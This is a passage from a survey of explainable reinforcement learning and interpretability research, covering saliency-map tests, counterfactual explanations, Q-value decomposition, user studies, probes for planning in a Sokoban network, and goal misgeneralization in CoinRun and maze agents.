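In Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they froze it, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers every few steps. They ran 50 samples of each version for 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change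 in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

The third claim, that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers changed the distances themselves, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04. The supposed pattern was therefore mostly absent from the recordings and almost entirely absent from the experiment.

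A simulator makes these tests possible because it stores the position of every object and draws the screen from that information. A researcher can move the wall and have the game redraw the picture, so the new image still obeys the game's rules. The agent can then play on, which lets the researcher compare its later behaviour as well as its next action. A photograph has no such record. Someone can edit its pixels, but the result may be an image that no camera would produce, and the network's response to it may mean little. However, Atrey and colleagues point out that one could also make their Breakout changes by editing pixels, with more work.

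Their results undermine the claims based on saliency maps more than the maps themselves. The displayed score was salient, and changing it did harm the agent's play, so the map correctly marked the score as important, but it couldn't show how the agent used it. The Breakout result is also compatible with an agent that aims at tunnels on one side of the screen, where it usually digs them, and has no general concept of a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

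### Counterfactuals and unreachable states

If a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, a counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have approved the same application with an income of £34,000. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the standard way to find such a case. Given a model $f$, an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, a computer searches for the input $x'$ that minimises

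$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is small if the model's output for $x'$ is close to the desired output, the second is small if $x'$ is similar to $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Early methods for agents kept this definition but replaced the input with a state and the output with an action.

In the gridworld with coloured keys and locks, suppose the agent is carrying a blue key and moves right, towards the blue lock, and a user asks why it didn't move left, towards the red one. One explanation is that it would have moved left if it had been carrying a red key. This hypothetical state differs from the real one only in the key's colour, but if the agent can't put a key down, it can no longer reach that state.

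In another very similar state, there is a wall just to the right of the agent. The agent moves left here too, but only to get around the wall, and it still ends up at the blue lock. This counterfactual produces the requested action without changing the agent's goal, so the user doesn't learn why the agent is ignoring the red lock.

Gajcin and Dusparic therefore redefine both parts of a counterfactual, the changed cause and the resulting outcome. The cause can be a feature of the state, the agent's goal, its preference between objectives, an unexpected event, or an expectation such as a law or social convention. The outcome can be one action, a plan or the whole policy. These combine into 15 kinds of counterfactual, of which the older methods covered only one.

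One example is an autonomous taxi that takes a longer route than its passenger expects. The useful explanation is that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and that it would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. Describing what the taxi would have done on different roads or in different traffic would not explain its choice as well.

A counterfactual about an agent's goal requires a goal that can be changed. Some agents receive their goal as an input, so a researcher can change that input and see what the agent does. An agent trained on a single reward has no such input, and retraining it on a different reward would produce a different agent.

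A year later, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, addressed the problem of unreachable states. Their method starts from the current state and searches through sequences of actions, so any counterfactual it finds comes with a route to it. The search favours states that

- take few actions to reach;
- lie on routes that the agent itself would be likely to take;
- still lead to the requested action in most simulations, despite random events along the way.

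RACCER was tested on a small grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon and where trees and walls can grow back. It was compared with GANterfactual-RL, an image generator that is meant to turn the current state into a similar one where the agent takes the requested action. Only 58% of the generator's states led to that action, and 24% were impossible under the rules of the game, often because it had added or removed trees and walls. All of RACCER's counterfactuals were possible and led to the requested action.

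However, RACCER found no counterfactual for about a quarter of the requests. In about two-thirds of these cases, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action. The comparison may also be unfair to the generator, which was optimised for images, not grids. RACCER also changes only the state and explains only one action, so most of the 15 kinds remain untried. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual methods for agents have so far been limited to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

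### Dividing a Q-value by type of reward

An agent's Q-values already summarise the expected consequences of each action, which gives researchers something to explain that a classifier doesn't have. The difficulty is that a Q-value is a single number. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) that divides the reward into meaningful components and learns a separate Q-function for each. The components add up to the original:

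$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, as long as every component is calculated for an agent that goes on to follow the same policy $\pi$.

Take the gridworld with ice again, with the 2% chance of slipping that made the short route better. If later rewards count in full, the Q-values divide as follows:

| Action | Steps | Slipping | Total |
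|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across the ice | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| Up, to take the detour | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Going right gains 6 points by saving time and loses 4 through the risk of slipping, so it is better than the detour by 2 points. If the chance of slipping rose enough to make the detour better, only the slipping component would change, so a user could see the reason.

A table like this is hard to read when there are many components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues show only the most important reasons for and against an action. The method also depends on how the reward was designed. If a Go agent is rewarded only for winning, its reward can't be divided into components.

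### Dividing a Q-value by time

A Q-value also hides when rewards arrive. In the diabetes example, the Q-values favour the smaller insulin dose, but a doctor would probably also want to know that the large dose works at first and causes trouble later. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover this information. For any outcome $o$ that a user cares about, they define the expected outcome $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

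$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right].$$

If the outcome is the reward, adding up these values with the usual discount gives back the Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

For the large dose, the sequence is $+1, -1, -1$, and for the smaller dose it is $-1, +1, +1$. The outcome can also be an event, such as dangerously low blood sugar, in which case $O_h$ is the probability that the event happens at step $h$.

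Ruggeri and colleagues estimate these values by first learning $F_h$, the expected discounted total over the first $h$ steps, for every $h$ up to a chosen limit. They then subtract neighbouring totals to get the value for one step, $O_h = (F_{h+1} - F_h)/\gamma^h$. The method can learn from data collected by a more exploratory policy. This matters when a user asks "why not the other action?", because the agent rarely or never takes that action.

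They tested the method on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel, with a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. They compared two states that differed only in the amount of fuel:

| | 10 units of fuel | 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Unlikely | Most likely in steps 4–12 |
| Picking up the passenger | Most likely in steps 4–5 | From about step 18 |
| Dropping off the passenger | Most likely in steps 9–10 | From about step 23 |

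A difference of one unit of fuel therefore changes the plan. A list of the most important inputs might include the fuel level in both states without revealing this change. The probabilities also show that the taxi may still refuel when it starts with 10 units, because it heads for the gas station if it meets traffic early on.

The task was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to calculate the exact probabilities and check the estimates against them. The average squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they call the explanations reliable. But the worst estimate of the probability of running out of fuel was off by 0.17 for actions that the policy chose and by 0.34 for actions it didn't choose. Explanations that compare a chosen action with an unchosen one need both estimates, so a few of them could be badly wrong. The researchers didn't test the explanations on people.

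### Choosing which moments to show

Another way to explain a policy is to show someone what it does. An episode can last thousands of steps, most of them uneventful, so the problem is to select the ones worth watching. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, ranks states by the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this equals the weight VIPER uses to build decision trees. In the corridor with one door, a short summary would therefore show the agent at the door.

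Gajcin and Dusparic note that the ranking of states is sensitive to the number of actions. An action that is disastrous almost everywhere, such as driving off the road, makes nearly every state look important. The ranking also relies on the agent's own Q-value estimates, which can be wrong. Later methods therefore also use other criteria, such as how rarely the agent visits a state or how uncertain it is about what to do there.

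A summary shows what its designer thought important, which may not be what the viewer wants to know. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request clips instead. On a simulated highway, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, and can add a condition such as staying behind another car throughout. The system translates the request into a logical formula and searches recorded episodes for matches.

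Amitai and colleagues compared this system with HIGHLIGHTS on a debugging task. They built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car in the lane below it on the screen. From then on, it tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. They first guessed after watching two clips, then investigated with one of the two systems. An exact answer scored 3 points.

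| System | Students | Average score of first guess | Average final score | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The students with HIGHLIGHTS made better guesses at first, but three of them later abandoned the right answer for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't find clips that would test their ideas. With so few students, the difference in scores could easily be chance. The summaries also tended to show moments just before a crash, when the gap between the best and the worst action is large, and could leave out the earlier moment that triggered the fault. This problem doesn't depend on the number of students, because the most critical states may not include the cause when it comes long before its effect.

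### What people could do with the explanations

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hint pixels. Only 35.5% picked the other agent as having the more robust strategy. After they watched the videos again with saliency maps, 58.1% did. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of this gain may have come from seeing the agents a second time.

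Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether RACCER's counterfactuals helped people predict an agent's next action. The 121 participants included in the analysis studied ten states with explanations and then predicted the agent's action in ten others without them. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen the image generator's. The difference was statistically significant, but every participant had seen explanations, so the study did not measure how well people would have done if they had never seen any.

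The participants also had to choose between two agents, one that took cheap routes and one that took fast ones. Those given RACCER's explanations chose the right agent 53% of the time, and those given the generator's explanations did so 59% of the time. The difference was not significant, and random guessing would give 50%. People could therefore predict many of the agents' actions without being able to tell what the agents preferred.

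In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) compared people who received explanations with people who did not. The 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game and had to work out what had changed in the kitchen, such as an object being moved or removed. One group saw a video and four snapshots. The other also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. To make these pictures, the researchers trained a network to predict the previous state of the game from an action and its result. The pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the policy. However, the researchers had trained the agent to depend on a fixed kitchen so that any change would disrupt its behaviour. A more adaptable agent might not fail for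 such a clear reason.

Predicting the next action or finding a misplaced object doesn't require understanding what the agent is trying to achieve overall. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this directly. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards, so that one learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people a screen from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

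- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training;
- a text and chart of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, an idea close to that of Ruggeri and colleagues;
- a sentence describing the agent's next action;
- a saliency map for the next action.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The last column of the table counts only answers rated "confident" or "very confident".

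| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two explanations that covered the future did better than the two that covered only the next action, but only the video did better than guessing for all four goals. With the expected rewards, people did well only on the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they recognised 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it.

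The saliency maps misled people: the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a given goal may differ from those the network uses. Atrey and colleagues' results would lead us to expect such mistakes, since researchers who study such maps for a living also drew wrong conclusions from them.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 859 answers people gave with confidence, 38% were right. For the sentence about the next action, confident answers were slightly less accurate than unconfident ones. People also rated that sentence almost as easy to understand as the video (3.5 and 3.6 out of 5), although they did far worse with it. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, which used other explanations and tasks, also found that people performed poorly while feeling confident. Researchers who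 only ask users whether an explanation was helpful could therefore choose one that doesn't work.

The study was limited to a single game, some participants said the instructions confused them, and the agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals. It also had no group that simply watched the agent play from the screen in question. The best of the four explanations was itself a video of the agent playing, so ordinary footage might have worked as well.

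The clearest successes are with faults that have a single cause, such as hint pixels or a missing object in a kitchen. In each of those studies, the researchers had planted the cause, so they knew what participants should find. A developer whose robot behaves oddly has no known answer to check against, and none of these studies had people look for a fault that was unknown to the researchers.

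## Plans and goals inside policy networks

The methods in those studies explain an agent from outside, by replaying its behaviour, changing its input or listing the rewards it expects. Some of Nanda's questions are hard to answer that way. An agent that plans ten moves ahead may play identically to one that has learned many good habits. An agent that seeks the coin also behaves just like one that runs to the end of the level, as long as the coin is there. To tell such agents apart, researchers have looked for models of the environment, plans and goals in the networks' activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and action.

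### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Early work looked for something simpler. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no knowledge of how people play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues asked whether it had nevertheless arrived at concepts that human players use. As Nanda explains in *200 COP in MI*, they used linear probes. From a layer's activations $g$, a linear probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

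$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g,$$

and gives the answer with the highest score. To probe for "is the king in check?", for example, a researcher would fit the weights $w_k$ on positions with known answers and test the probe on others. If a weighted sum is enough to get the answer right, the activations contain the concept in an easily readable form.

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They also probed the network during training, found that many of these concepts appeared suddenly, and compared the concepts' order of appearance with the history of human chess.

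Probes designed for supervised models worked on AlphaZero without changes, because a chess concept can depend on the position alone, just as the label for a dog's breed depends on the photograph. But the probes didn't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves.

### Reading a concept and using it

Suppose a dosing network copies the patient's age into its activations, but its later layers give those activations no weight. A probe could decode the age perfectly, yet the age would have no effect on the dose. To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Researchers also train a similar probe on the input as a baseline, because a probe may compute a concept from raw information that the network merely passes along.

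A heuristic links a pattern directly to a move, such as "if the box is left of the target, push right". A model of the environment also represents the move's result. To show that an agent has such a model, researchers need to find a part of the network that predicts the result of a move in a given situation, and show that altering this part changes the agent's choices accordingly.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the activations and if changing the activations changes the later actions to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by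 predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Finding information about the future in a network is weak evidence of planning by itself. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that this information may only be useful for the current prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), also about language models, therefore requires a plan to affect both the planned output and the steps that prepare for it.

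Goals are the hardest to identify, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that no established method exists for reliably attributing them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a useful check by measuring an agent's return on both the intended goal and the wrong goal that researchers suspect. An agent that does badly on the intended goal but well on the other is capable and pursuing the wrong goal, while one that does badly on both may simply be incompetent. Inside the network, the corresponding evidence would be activations that represent a target and redirect the agent when edited.

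### Objects in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went beyond reading concepts. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs action probabilities and a value, which estimates future reward. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of completing the level, somewhat discounted for delay.

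"Understanding RL Vision" studies an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. It groups the activations of one hidden layer into a few features and calculates how much each feature raises or lowers the value, which is the network's estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level. Many of the features are recognisable as detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and platform edges. The analysis also explains some of the agent's errors. At one point, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

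To test their reading, they edited the network's weights by hand to blind it to one kind of hazard. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted what caused the failures:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

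The network therefore uses these features. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The blinded network failed because of them less often, so it must have had other ways of detecting them.

The agent's features were much easier to interpret when it had trained on many different game levels. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. On average, they found about 20% of the features interpretable with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features arise when the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. They call this hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

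### Planned moves in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence about planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled area. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It nevertheless solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, and the researchers argued that it had learned to plan. Problem 8.14 on Nanda's list was to look inside a small agent of this kind for evidence of planning.

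The network, called DRC, suits this purpose. It has three layers, which run three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick. Each layer keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board, so researchers can examine what the network has stored about a given square.

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. These labels depend on what the agent does later, not just on the board, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended.

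Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer had stored for one square, but it did far better than a similar probe given the input. When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the first few moves, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves better after more ticks.

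Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. On squares along the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction they wanted. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights of random, untrained probes:

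| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's walk, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and handmade, and the 200 of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans also consists mainly of examples in which a bad route disappeared, so it is weaker than the evidence that plans affect the agent's behaviour.

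### Reading 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC network and tested it on standard hard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened.

They also used a more precise intervention, which makes the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. For a probe with weights $p$, the new activations are

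$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

If $h = (2, 1)$, $p = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = 10$, the score is 3, and adding 3.5 to each activation raises it to 10.

The table compares how well each probe detected a concept with how often changing that concept changed the agent's behaviour to match. The accuracy column gives the F1 score. In the last column, a success means that at least one of several alternatives worked without obviously ruining the puzzle.

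| Concept | Accuracy of reading | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was often right, but changing its answer seldom changed what the agent did, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the agent acts on what the probe reads. The network may not store its choice of box in the form the probe reads, or it may compute the choice from the planned pushes. Some of the failures may also come from the editing method, which changes one square and leaves contradictory information about the others in place.

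### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this "pacing" gives the network more time to compute, and several results support this hypothesis.

Most circles began within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the agent's plan was worse than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68. The plan improved by 0.96 points per step during the circle, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

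New agents were also trained with the option to stand still at a smaller penalty than moving. They stood still more often as that penalty shrank, while the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. Most of the circles are not mistakes, even if they look that way from outside, but a few may be accidents.

### Channels that store moves and weights that extend them

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network made it, so *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store future moves. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten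 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes planned for the same square at different times.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases. For the agent's own steps, direct edits worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

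The network builds its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent mark the first few squares of possible routes.
2. Other kernels extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
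3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route. These can also spread back along it and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers checked the third step by making the negative numbers at walls positive in one level. The network then tried to plan a route through the wall. Across many levels, the same change stopped the plan from fading in 85% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 49% for the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

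The kernels also explain why the agent fails on very large levels. As a simplified example, suppose that a route keeps 80% of its strength each time it grows by one square. After 25 squares, only $0.8^{25} \approx 0.4\%$ is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 means each extension keeps 96%, which leaves 36% after 25 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 means each extension adds 12%, so the strength grows exponentially. Similarly, the real network could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, and multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. On a larger level, a factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic.

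This is good evidence that the network contains part of a model of its environment. The kernels encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and the negative numbers encode which pushes are impossible. But the preference for straight lines is a heuristic built into that model, so the network doesn't fit neatly into either of Nanda's categories, a model or a bundle of heuristics.

It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it doesn't, because they found neither simultaneous plans nor a value for each plan. In 2025, they found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, but the strength of a route isn't an ordinary estimate of return. When they started the network with two unfinished routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the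 13-square route over the 7-square one. It normally prefers shorter routes only because they connect sooner.

Similar channels and kernels also appear in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The analysis does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan. It also leaves 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled.

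### The coin that moved

The small mismatch between the Sokoban agent's behavior and its reward, which penalizes every step, is harmless. In CoinRun, the mismatch between the reward and what the agent pursued was much larger. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the moved-coin experiment that Nanda cites, in which the agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

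A success rate can hide which goal an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Hilton and colleagues' inspection had not predicted this failure. They found a feature that detected coins and raised the value estimate, so a reader would have expected the agent to seek the coin. But when other researchers ran the same published network on levels where the coin had been moved, the agent ran past it too. In training, the coin had always been next to the final wall, so training examples couldn't show whether the feature responded to the coin alone or to a coin beside a wall. The network had also mistaken a background shape for a coin, and that shape was next to a wall, which in hindsight was a small clue.

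Researchers also applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer raised the agent's estimated value, and the value rose much more as the agent approached the final wall. But the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so unfamiliar graphics may account for part of the change. The failure was also already visible in the agent's behavior.

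Hilton and colleagues could have run a better test on the original levels by blinding the network to the coin, as they had done with buzzsaws and enemies. If the agent had still finished its levels, they would have known that it didn't need to see the coin to find its way. That wouldn't have proved that it would ignore a coin elsewhere, but it would have been a good reason to move the coin and find out.

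An agent's behavior was easier to predict when people could read its policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a tree, trained with SYMPOL, for an agent that had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. The researchers inferred that it would get stuck if the goal or the lava moved, and tests confirmed this. People also found the wrong rule by reading the tree before they designed a test for it in the case of the Pong agent that followed the opponent's paddle.

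More varied training also prevents the CoinRun failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level during training, and the agent learned to collect it anywhere. To use this remedy, the developer must know which feature to vary.

### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for these goals inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters.

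"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" first examines an agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner divide. Three distances in the maze predicted which way the agent would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it. Path length alone would not produce this effect, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit.

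About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

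Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this control by the average probability per step of walking directly to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent with a constant probability of 0.695 per step would complete a ten-step route without a detour only $0.695^{10} \approx 2.6\%$ of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

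Editing the cheese channels redirects a whole series of moves towards a new place, as we would expect if the channels represented a goal. This suggests that they do more than track an object's position, as channels in an image classifier may do for a dog. However, the channels don't explain why the agent pursues the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, and Mini and colleagues identified no comparable channels for the corner.

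### Predicting goals from training

Developers may be able to predict an agent's goals without looking inside it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some for one goal and others for two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairs, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

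They first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. In their model, each object has a score $s$, and an agent chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although the training had not required this consistency.

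Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. They assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and that training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and that both features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red is already worth 2, so training adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. If the next goal is a black diamond, black and diamond get 2 each. In both cases, cross keeps its value of 2, although the agent is no longer rewarded for reaching it.

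The real agents showed both patterns. Old values persisted, and a feature shared by the two goals held back the learning of new ones. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It can predict the effects of two training stages when fitted only to agents trained in one, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. All the agents had the same design, and shape usually influenced them more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem, so such preferences don't carry over from one setting to another.

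### Comparison with image classifiers

These studies took most of their tools from supervised learning with little or no change. Probes, attribution and activation editing all worked on policy networks, as Nanda had expected.

Feature visualisation, a standard interpretability tool, starts with random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. It works well on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but on the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour, even after Hilton and colleagues tried many variations. They think this is because an agent can solve CoinRun with simple visual shortcuts, which behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. If so, the problem comes more from the game's simple graphics than from reinforcement learning, and a classifier trained on the same images might have it too.

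Interpretability research on policy networks differs from research on supervised models more in its questions than in its tools. An image classifier has no later actions to plan, so the probes for future box pushes have no equivalent there. It also has nothing like an agent's estimate of future reward.

Goals have a partial counterpart in supervised models. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has learned the wrong cue, much like the CoinRun agent. But when shown a cow on a beach, the classifier only gives the wrong label, whereas the CoinRun agent skilfully crosses an entire level to reach the wrong place. Among supervised models, language models come closest to raising the same questions.

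### Small networks in tidy worlds

These results come from small networks in simple worlds. DRC has 1.29 million parameters, and its layers keep a separate record for each square of the board, which makes plans unusually easy to find. Researchers also chose Sokoban because they already suspected that this network planned. In a robot that sees through a camera, nobody knows in advance where a plan would be stored or which concepts to probe for.

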